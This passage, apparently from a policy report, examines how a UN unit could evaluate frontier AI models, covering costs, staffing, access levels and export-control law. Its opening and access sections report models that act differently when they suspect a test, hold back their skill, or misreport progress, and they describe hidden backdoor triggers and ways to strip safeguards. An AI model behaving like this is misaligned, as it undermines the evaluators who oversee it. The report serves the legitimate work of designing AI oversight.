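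Evidence is mixed on how models behave when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of how safely models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the other dangerous tasks. If awareness caused the whole difference and the model suspected a test a fifth of the time, evaluators would measure a rate of 36% (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 39) when the rate in real use was 39%. If it always suspected a test, they would measure 24%. But in one case the model wrote that refusing might be the right response, concluded that it was probably expected to pour the liquid for the test, and poured it.

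*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers directly changed models' awareness that they were being tested. The models' behaviour also changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no mention of testing is only weak evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

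The unit could run Li and colleagues' free tool on its own tasks and rewrite the ones that models most easily recognise as tests. If it had access to a model's internal activity, it could also try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, which has worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. But a sealed network with a hidden file will always look somewhat like an exercise. This is a bigger problem for tests of whether an agent obeys the rules when it thinks nobody is checking than for hacking tests, where a success is convincing whatever the model believed.

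A UN unit would sometimes have to report that a test failed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model was aligned because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The UN unit would need the same freedom to decline on day 30, even with governments waiting. Each report should give the model version, token limits, number of attempts, filters in use and any signs that the model recognised the test. It should also describe how the model carried out the tasks, since two models with the same score can behave differently. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives the example of one model misreporting its progress more often than another.

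### What a year of testing would cost

The cost of running a model through a set of tests is:

tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

The example unit would run 500 tasks ten times each on every model. At an average of 2 million tokens per attempt, it would use 10 billion tokens per model. At a round price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000 per model, or $600,000 a year for six models.

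Developers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model prices, lists the same rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the tokens an agent uses are input, because the software resends the whole history of the attempt at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction companies' finances, about 97% of the tokens were input. With that mix, Fable 5.2 costs an average of $8.96 per million tokens (0.97 × 8 + 0.03 × 40).

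Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that its computers have kept from an earlier step. If 90% of all tokens were billed at that rate, the average price would fall to $1.94 per million (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.07 × 8 + 0.03 × 40). The table uses this lower average in every row except the first.

| Tests for each model | Tokens | Cost per model | Six models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, ten attempts, 2 million tokens each, no discount | 10 billion | $89,600 | $538,000 |
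| The same, with the discount | 10 billion | $19,400 | $116,000 |
| The same, but 50 of the tasks get 50 million tokens per attempt | 34 billion | $66,000 | $396,000 |
| All 500 tasks get 50 million tokens per attempt | 250 billion | $485,000 | $2.9 million |
| A separate set of ten very long tasks, five attempts, 1 billion tokens each | 50 billion | $97,000 | $582,000 |

The separate set allows for tasks that would take a person about a week. AISI expects agents to need billions of tokens for such tasks. The discount affects the cost as much as the choice of tasks does. Without the discount, using 50 million tokens for every attempt would cost over $13 million a year.

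Published costs suggest that these figures are about right. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and under $60 at most. At $10 each, the unit's 5,000 attempts would cost $50,000 a model. *AutoformBench* cost $125,606 for 3,069 attempts, or about $41 each. At that rate, the unit would spend about $205,000 a model. The hardest tests cost the most and are often the least informative, since failed attempts accounted for 62% of the spending on *AutoformBench*.

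Ordinary benchmarks are much cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight of them. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of test. *EarthVerse* (2026), a set of earth-science tasks, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5, which scored 85, and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 74.

Tests of open-ended research would cost the most. Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 of model use on the AES result and about the same on an attack that halved the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. To test whether a new model could do comparable work, the unit might have to spend more on one problem than on its 500 standard tasks. If the model failed, the unit wouldn't know whether it would have succeeded with another week.

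Falling prices will give the unit limited help, because it would always be testing new models at new prices, on harder tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than the version before it, but AISI's limit for hacking tests has risen 20-fold from its earlier 2.5 million tokens. Falling prices have more effect on how long a finding stays true. If Epoch AI's trend holds for cryptography, an attack that cost $100,000 to find in July 2026 would cost less than $8,000 a year later, and many more people could afford it.

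### Renting processors and training a model further

For an open-weight model, the unit could rent chips instead of paying a developer. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fill a terabyte. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each would hold them with little room to spare, so the unit would rent 16. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, renting them for 30 days would cost about $46,000 (16 chips × 720 hours × $4).

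Buying access from the developer may be cheaper than renting hardware. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Willison, and promised to publish its weights in early November. At those prices, the 500 standard tasks would cost about $22,000 without any discount. Renting would cost about twice as much, but for hacking and biology tests it is worth the money because the unit could keep its private tasks away from the developer and run the test offline.

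Rented chips would also let the unit train a model further, to remove its safeguards or improve a skill. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so training a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time on a billion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so this would take about 210 chip-hours and cost less than $1,000. Real projects waste capacity and need trial runs, so a project might need 20 runs that each take four times as long, which would cost about $67,000.

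A sensible annual budget would cover the 500 tasks, longer attempts at 50 of them, the ten very long tasks, and rented chips and further training for two open-weight models. These would cost about $1.2 million. Another 25% for repeating tests after staff find a fault brings the total to $1.5 million a year, which is less than the cost of ten staff at the IAEA safeguards department's average cost per person.

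Building a frontier model takes far more compute than the unit's tests. The further training in this example takes about one 300,000th of the usual 10²⁶-operation threshold for extra scrutiny. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, the company spends the unit's annual compute budget in about 20 minutes. To train its own frontier models, a UN body would need data centres, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion.

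### Where the UN could find the compute

AISI can use Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions an AISI study there, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, of how corrupted training data affects a model. Research like that needs a supercomputer because it requires training models repeatedly. AISI doesn't need one to test closed models, because they run on the developer's computers. Other national institutes appear to publish little about the machines they use.

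The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) provides shared computing services to UN organisations. It could host the unit's ordinary servers, including the simulated networks, but there appears to be no public count of the AI chips it owns. The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), the Swiss initiative that the Advisory Body suggested as a starting point for its network, has closer links to a large supply of chips. Its founders include ETH Zurich, whose supercomputing centre runs Alps, a machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The 16 chips the unit needs would be less than 0.2% of that total.

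Lenders may restrict what the unit runs on borrowed machines. ICAIN exists to support development projects, and the operators of a scientific supercomputer may not want hacking agents on it. Waiting in their queues would use up some of the unit's 30 days. Their administrators could also read the private tasks, which would give a government that hosted the unit an advantage over the others. The regional chip pools proposed in Bridgetown would raise the same problems. For 16 chips, a commercial contract is simpler, provided the supplier is not Google, Microsoft or another company with a stake in the models under test.

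A lack of compute is therefore unlikely to stop the UN from testing models, but slow access could be a problem. Suppose an ordinary attempt takes two hours and each of the 500 longer ones takes 20, for a total of 19,000 hours. If the developer lets the unit run 50 attempts at once, they will take 16 of its 30 days, not counting the very long tasks. A higher limit would cost the developer little, and the unit should agree on the limit with the developer before the 30 days begin.

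Checking the results is harder to speed up. Mythos Preview found its attack on the weakened AES in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack was correct. A UN unit without a cryptographer could have spent its whole 30 days checking that one result.

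## Recruiting and keeping engineers under UN rules

Most of the unit's work requires permanent staff who know the tests and can start as soon as a model arrives, but it could hire a cryptographer by the day when needed.

### How many people the unit needs

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job board listed openings in teams working on cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, alignment, attacks on safeguards, and shared software. The example unit needs a similar mix on a smaller scale.

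| Role | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | 9 | Build the test environments, run the models, read the transcripts |
| Cyber specialists | 4 | Design hacking exercises and judge the attacks |
| Biology specialists | 3 | Write and grade laboratory tasks |
| Loss-of-control researchers | 3 | Design situations in which an agent could break the rules |
| Security and infrastructure staff | 5 | Contain the tests, protect private tasks, stay on call |
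| Statisticians | 2 | Decide how many attempts to run and what the results support |
| Report writers | 2 | Explain the findings to governments |
| Head of unit and administrator | 2 | Deal with developers, states and UN rules |

The unit would have 30 staff, 26 of them technical. Six 30-day tests would fill half the year if run one at a time, but rival developers often release models within weeks of each other, so the unit needs enough engineers to test two at once. The engineers would spend much of the rest of the year writing tasks. Replacing a third of the unit's 500 tasks each year would occupy nearly four people full-time if each new task took a week to write, solve and check. The five security and infrastructure staff would each be on call one week in five.

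A team of 30 looks lean compared with existing institutes. DSIT, the British science ministry, reports that AISI has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. From its founding in late 2023 to March 2026, that averages about one model a year for every eight technical staff. At that rate, testing six models a year would take 48 people. But AISI's staff also do research that the example unit would not, such as a study of how chatbots change political opinions. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the US government's testing centre would need $13.7 million a year to follow AI progress and run evaluations. At IFP's cost of about $350,000 per person, that pays for 39 people, who would cover far more than six models.

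### What comparable bodies pay

Figures for the EU and for METR in this table are approximate.

| Body | Staff | Funding | Technical pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | About $80 million a year (November 2026) | £65,000–£145,000, or $87,000–$195,000 (September 2026) |
| US testing centre | No published figure found | $10 million a year (November 2026) | About $195,000 in IFP's cost model |
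| EU AI Office | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) | No separate figure found for its safety unit | From about €50,000 before allowances (2025) |
| METR | A few dozen (2025) | Donations | Often above $250,000 (2025) |

The British headcount comes from the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement. The two government budgets come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts the American centre's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The gap may widen because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for the American centre in 2027, close to the $26 million IFP considers enough for a limited version.

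The AI Security Institute pays engineers more than other civil servants by adding a "technical allowance" to their base salary. *Misuse Red Team*, another of its job advertisements, lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 for an engineer at the top of the scale. Two people lead the institute as equals, but it advertised the post of director, who runs policy and operations, at £100,000 to £162,500 and that of chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000.

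*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that many of the lab's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called working there a government "tour of duty". In 2025 the leading AI companies commonly advertised salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus shares.

### UN pay and the cost of the unit

The UN grades its professional staff from P-1 to P-5, with directors above them. An experienced engineer would usually be a P-4 and a team leader a P-5. Each receives a base salary that is the same everywhere and a post adjustment for the local cost of living. On the 2025 scale, a P-4 starting in New York took home roughly $150,000 a year and a P-5 roughly $180,000, before pension and health contributions. Most countries don't tax UN salaries. The United States taxes its citizens on them, but the UN refunds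 the tax.

A P-4 in New York takes home more than AISI's best-paid ordinary engineers, though New York rents offset part of the difference. An AISI engineer on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, or $119,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

The UN also pays for pensions, health insurance, home leave and part of the school fees of staff who work abroad. If these add 45% to take-home pay, a P-4 costs about $218,000 a year and a P-5 $261,000. With 20 people at P-4 and ten at P-5, the example unit would spend $7.0 million a year on staff, more than four times its compute budget.

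To compete with a laboratory, the UN would have to match an engineer's after-tax pay, which is about $240,000 on a salary of $400,000 in San Francisco. The table uses higher salaries for the 26 technical staff and keeps the other four on the UN scale. In the last row, benefits stay at the P-4 amount because school fees don't rise with salary.

| Offer the UN would match | Take-home pay per engineer | Annual staff cost of the unit |
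|---|---|---|
| None: the ordinary UN scale | $150,000–$180,000 | $7.0 million |
| A salary of $400,000 | $240,000 | $10.0 million |
| A package of $2 million, including shares | About $1 million | $29 million |

Matching the middle offer would cost only $3 million a year more than paying on the UN scale, because the tax exemption closes much of the gap in take-home pay. At that salary, the unit could probably recruit good engineers who care about the job. It could not outbid a company for a famous researcher, and as a public body it would struggle to justify trying.

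The UN can't pay one team 60% more than its colleagues. The General Assembly, advised by the International Civil Service Commission, sets a single salary scale for the Secretariat and most agencies. The rules allow an incentive of up to 25% of base salary for scarce specialists. For a P-4, whose base salary was about $85,000, that is around $21,000 a year, less than a quarter of AISI's largest technical allowance.

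### Rules that slow hiring down

Experience requirements may exclude more good candidates than pay does. The UN normally asks for seven years of relevant work for a P-4 post and ten for a P-5, usually with an advanced degree. Large language models are so new that these requirements favor people who spent most of those years on other work. Xander Davies, who leads a team at AISI that breaks models' safeguards, was 25 when The New York Times interviewed him in May 2026 and would not qualify for either grade.

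Slow hiring is another obstacle. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that people in this field expect to start work about a week after applying. The UN Secretariat aims to select a candidate within 120 days of advertising a post, and has often missed that target. The successful candidate then needs time to work a notice period, get a visa and move.

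Slow hiring also leaves posts vacant. If engineers stay for two years and each replacement takes six months, every post is vacant for 6 months out of 30, so about five of the 26 technical posts are vacant at any time. If each replacement took one month, about one post would be vacant.

AISI had a similar problem with British rules on open competition. The Civil Service Commission let it hire small numbers of people outside those rules if the jobs were of agreed types and candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results and raised the allowance once it was satisfied. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) names the people hired, including a head of testing appointed for 24 months. The UN could come close to this with its existing rosters, which list candidates who have passed one competition and can be appointed without another.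 The unit would have to test and list perhaps a hundred engineers before it had jobs for them, and do so again every year, because the best would soon find other work.

Under the UN Charter, competence comes first in hiring, but the UN must also give due regard to recruiting from as many countries as possible. For many regular-budget posts, it calculates a desirable range for the number of staff from each country, based mainly on the country's contributions and UN membership. A manager who wants a fifth British or American engineer may have to explain why no suitable Brazilian or Kenyan applied. With only 30 posts for 193 member states, some states will always have grounds to complain about their representation.

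The rule would also help the unit be seen as impartial. AISI can employ foreigners, but it strongly prefers people eligible for British counter-terrorism clearance. A UN unit could have Chinese, Indian and American engineers work on the same test.

The UN80 reform makes it hard to request new posts. In 2025 Guterres proposed cutting about 2,700 posts from the 2026 regular budget, nearly a fifth of the total, partly because the UN was short of cash. Staff who lose their posts get preference for suitable vacancies. The unit would have to consider them, though few will be evaluation engineers, and hiring 30 well-paid new staff would draw attention from other departments.

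UN fixed-term contracts last from one to five years and carry no right to renewal. This deters some engineers, but many want to serve for only a few years. Relying on yearly grants to fund the unit would be a greater risk, because an engineer who had just written an unfavorable report on an American or Chinese model might need money from that country to keep her job.

### Ways round the pay gap

A government or foundation can't simply top up a UN engineer's salary, because the UN's staff regulations forbid staff to accept payment from any government and require approval for gifts from anyone else. The unit could still bring people in by other means.

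The quickest way to recruit engineers is to borrow them from governments. In an ordinary secondment, a government releases an engineer to join the UN's payroll and take instructions only from the UN. This solves the problem of finding people but saves no money. A government can also lend staff and keep paying them. If 12 of the 26 technical staff came this way, the UN would save about $2.8 million a year. But the General Assembly restricted this practice in 1997, after rich countries had filled many of the peacekeeping department's military posts with their own officers. The UN may now accept such staff only for very specialised skills that it lacks, or for urgent temporary work. An AI testing unit might qualify on both grounds at first, but after five years it would be harder to argue that the UN still lacked the skills.

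Weapons inspections in Iraq show the risk of relying on experts lent by governments. The UN Special Commission, created in 1991, needed missile engineers and biologists immediately and got most of them on loan from governments. It found and destroyed many weapons. But early in 1999, press reports revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq, and the Commission never regained its standing. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff, trained them itself and kept a roster of people it could call on. When the Security Council ordered inspections to resume in November 2002, the first teams were at work within three weeks. UNMOVIC had a steady income from Iraqi oil sales, which an AI unit would not have, and it did not have to compete with companies offering its inspectors several times their pay.

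Fellowships would bring in younger people for a year or two. The unit could follow the United States, where NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. A university could keep paying a biologist while she worked on the unit's tests. But a fellow who spent three months of a one-year term learning the system would have only nine months left for full work. The unit would also have to refuse money from foundations that hold large stakes in AI companies.

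Consultants can start sooner than staff, and a cryptographer may be needed for only a month. UN rules generally limit a consultant to 24 months of work in any 36-month period. The best consultants also work for developers, which is a more serious objection than the time limit. The unit could reasonably use them to check a result, but they shouldn't be the only people who know how a test works.

A separate legal body could set its own salaries and hiring rules, so the example unit could pay engineers $240,000 after tax and hire a 25-year-old as a team leader. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began under the World Health Organization's administration and left it at the end of 2008 to run its own staff system. The example unit would also need its own lawyers, payroll and agreement with a host country, which is a lot of administration for 30 people. States would have to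 agree to create it, and it might lose some of the authority of the UN's name.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which is independent of the UN but works with it, sets its own rules. It generally limits staff to seven years of service, so that inspectors bring recent experience and no group becomes permanent. The limit also forces out people who know the work, and the organisation has had to allow the rehiring of former inspectors. In an AI unit, a stay of two or three years is more realistic, well short of a seven-year limit.

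The most workable arrangement under present rules is probably a core of about 15 UN staff, hired from a roster, with the rest on secondment or fellowships. The core should include the head, the statisticians, the security staff and at least one leader for each of the three risks. No government should supply more than three people, and a secondee should not lead the test of a model from their own country.

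### Signs that the unit is failing

The American centre gives an idea of what to look for. It hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the head of its parent institute was still filling in, and the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money, but critics feared pressure to soften its findings.

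Vacancies in senior technical posts would be the earliest warning that the example unit was losing its ability to test models well. Administrators are easier to recruit, so total headcount can look healthy even when nobody left can tell a weak model from a badly run test. The unit should publish technical vacancies separately from other vacancies. If more than a quarter of the technical posts stay empty for six months, it should test fewer than six models so that it can test each one properly.

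The unit should also publish who pays each staff member. Dependence on one state can grow without anyone intending it, because the government with the most engineers can most easily lend another. A useful check is whether the unit could finish its current test if that government withdrew its engineers tomorrow.

Some engineers will leave for the companies whose models they tested. With two-year stays, about ten of the 26 would leave each year, and it would be normal for a few to join developers. If most of them did, governments would suspect that staff were writing reports with their next employer in mind. Departing staff would also remember the private tasks. The unit could retire the tasks that a leaver knew best, though each replacement would take about a week's work. It could also take people off a test as soon as they begin job talks with the developer of the model. Banning such jobs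 for a year or two would protect the unit better, but many candidates would then turn down its offers, especially if the contract lasted only two years.

Shares in AI companies create the same conflict while staff still work for the unit. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. Engineers who come from an AI company often hold its shares too, and the unit would have to ask them to sell before they tested models from that company or its rivals.

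## Getting access to the models

The unit can't test a closed model until its developer, or a government with power over the developer, allows it. The leaders' statement of September 2026, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for "sufficient access" for evaluators but doesn't define it. How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to find out.

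### What each kind of access reveals

Evaluators often get little access and little time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table starts with access that anyone can buy and ends with documents, which a company can hand over without giving any access to the model.

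| Access | Questions an evaluator can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? Do safeguards hold in other languages? | What the model can do without safeguards; any risk before release |
| Interface with safeguards removed | Can the model do the task when it doesn't refuse? | Whether it is holding back, and why it acts as it does |
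| Reasoning records and fine-tuning | Did the model try? Did it write that it suspected a test? Does further training bring out more skill? | Behaviour that neither the written reasoning nor the training brings out |
| Weights on the developer's premises | Do its internal workings show signs of deception? Can small internal changes defeat its safeguards? | Whether the result would hold up without the developer's machines and supervision |
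| Weights held by the evaluator | The same questions, offline and as often as needed | How the developer trained the model; which version the public is using |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | How did training go? Did the company's own tests give worse results? | Whatever the company left out or never measured |

A tester with only the public interface can test only the released version of the model, with its safeguards in place, and limits on the number of requests can leave too few attempts for a reliable result. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), outside regulators investigating an incident usually start with only this access and need the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get more.

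Removing the safeguards is the easiest improvement, but the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Some interfaces also show the probability the model assigns to each token. The evaluator can then feed in the forbidden answer and multiply its token probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give it. If the answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 63% each, the result is about 1 in 10,000 (0.63²⁰), and the calculation needs only one pass through the model. This method covers only that exact wording, so the model could still give the same instructions in other words. Developers have a reason to withhold token probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's design.

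Other dangers are almost impossible to find by prompting a model. For example, somebody may have trained it to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10¹⁴ three-word phrases, far too many to try. Charnock and colleagues conclude from earlier research that tests limited to inputs and outputs are unreliable for finding such triggers.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, helps to detect when a model is holding back. If a model solves 10% of the hacking tasks before training on a dozen worked examples and 60% afterwards, it probably had most of the skill already, because a dozen examples can't teach much. If its score doesn't change, it may still be holding back, because the training may have been poor.

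An evaluator who can use the weights can record activations, the numbers that pass through a model's layers as it works. She might run several hundred true statements and several hundred lies through the model and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. She could then apply the classifier while the model reports on its own work. She could also alter the activations directly to see whether the model complies with a request it had refused, which can expose weaknesses that rewording the prompt would not. A developer can allow all this at its offices, or through a special interface, without handing over a copy of the model.

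A tester who held the model's weights would learn little more about the model, but she would be independent of the developer. The developer couldn't see her private tasks or switch the model off, and she could repeat the test a year later.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to training details, logs and company documents "outside-the-box", since it doesn't depend on access to the model's internals. METR relied on such records in August, when it explained the agents' motives without access to the main model. Companies can offer much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR only a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful if the company is honest, but an evaluator can't check it without the full results.

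To test for its three risks, the example unit would need an interface without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, the ability to fine-tune the model, and the developer's own test reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest roughly this amount of access for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. They would add access to the model's internal workings when a decision to release it depends on the test result. The unit could limit visits to developers' premises to one or two models a year, chosen because their first scores were alarming or suspiciously low.

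The unit would also have to check that the version it tested matches the one released. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so a test that starts a month earlier may be of a version the public never gets. To check, the unit could repeat 50 of its 500 standard tasks on the released version, which would cost about $2,000 at the discounted price for Fable 5.2.

### Who can require a company to cooperate

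Most outside testing now rests on voluntary agreements. By June 2026 the American testing centre had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). A UN body could sign similar agreements. These could in principle cover any kind of access in the table, but in practice evaluators often get only an interface. A company can also let an agreement lapse after an unwelcome report.

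Governments can also make testing a condition of selling a model, and the EU comes closest to doing this. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model on the European market, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is close to the example unit's 30 days. They agree to provide "appropriate" access as well, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice.

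The Commission could perhaps appoint UN engineers as its experts, which might be the quickest way to get access to a reluctant company's model. The engineers would then work for the EU, under its rules and on its questions. They would probably still not have access to a model that a company uses only internally.

A law in the developer's home state could cover unreleased models as well, but neither the United States nor China appears to have a law that gives UN testers access. A treaty could require both to pass one, as nuclear safeguards agreements do for access to power companies. The unit can test open-weight models without special permission if their licences allow testing, as most do.

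No UN body can directly compel a company to give access to its models. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on a subject like this. The Security Council can bind states, as it did when it required Iraq to admit weapons inspectors. It could in theory require states to open their AI laboratories, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision. If the decision passed, governments would have to enforce it against companies under their own laws.

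### The United States: government first, then chosen partners

The home state matters most because it can stop a willing company from cooperating. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary route for testing models before release. A developer can give the government a powerful new model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order expressly bars its use to create a licensing requirement.

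A UN unit could at best become one of the partners. The White House has not published the detailed framework, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Even close allies can't take access for granted. The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for science and technology told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). The UN would have a harder time persuading Washington because China and Russia are members.

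The order of access also creates a timing problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. If the example unit had been one of the partners, it would have had 12 days with the model before the launch and would have reported 18 days after it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a scheme is voluntary "in name only". A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Whether the scheme is called voluntary makes little difference to a UN tester, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill is unlikely to share a model against the government's wishes.

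Companies had a recent example of a government restricting who could use frontier models. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the letter ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

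The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. An independent test might have helped settle how dangerous the method was, but under the terms of the letter, a foreign tester would have lost access just when its work was most useful.

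### Whether a UN test counts as an export

The June letter relied on export-control law, so a developer's lawyers would ask whether letting the UN test a model is an export. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, includes international organisations in its definition of a "foreign person", so the UN counts as foreign even at its headquarters in New York. If the department sent another such letter, an American engineer might need a licence to test the model at her UN office, even though she could use it at home without one.

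Handing over weights is the clearest case. Rozenshtein considers them "the actual technology item itself", and giving them to a foreign person would probably count as releasing technology, though it wouldn't always need a licence. The Biden administration added some model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025. The Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on a named company by letter, without notice.

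It is less clear that remote use counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends prompts and reads replies never receives the technology, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a rival might copy the model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

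The model's answers may cause more trouble for a tester. Rozenshtein notes that export rules can cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyber-attacks. A hacking evaluation tries to get that kind of information from a model. If an attack worked, the unit's New York office might need a licence to send the transcript to colleagues in Geneva, even if it had needed none to use the model.

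At present the unit could probably test an American model remotely without a licence, unless Commerce had sent a letter about it. It shouldn't rely on that, because if it did need a licence, US rules would allow up to 90 days to settle the application, three times as long as the unit's whole test. It would be sensible to seek standing approval in advance, covering named developers, staff and types of test output.

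### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls, which are less strict for remote users. The draft adds 40 technologies to an export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require approval for exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Developers may still serve foreign users through apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported, but the controls cover deploying restricted models overseas.

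According to the journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology falls under China's restrictions if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. A model also falls under the restrictions if it uses data that China classes as important, and under the ban if it uses "core" data. Technology that companies have already made public is exempt.

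By these criteria, the models that most need testing are also the ones that China restricts. The unit could use a restricted model over the internet, but the developer would need approval to send the weights to the unit. Existing Chinese rules give officials 30 working days to consider an application to export restricted technology and another 15 to check the contract, so a licence could take nine weeks. It is less clear whether UN engineers could examine the weights in Beijing without a licence, especially if they took technical notes home.

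The draft could also affect the unit's own tools. It bans exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restricts exports of technology for using it to find software weaknesses. A Chinese institute might need a licence to lend the UN its hacking tests, and might not get one.

China is already applying an interim procedure. A social media account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This shows that companies can complete the process, but both were registering commercial releases. Officials might take longer over a request from a UN tester, which would be a new kind of case.

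### What a developer would demand, and what it would cost

The American order subjects the government's own access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. A UN unit could expect to face rules at least as strict. Axios reported that the framework also requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model.

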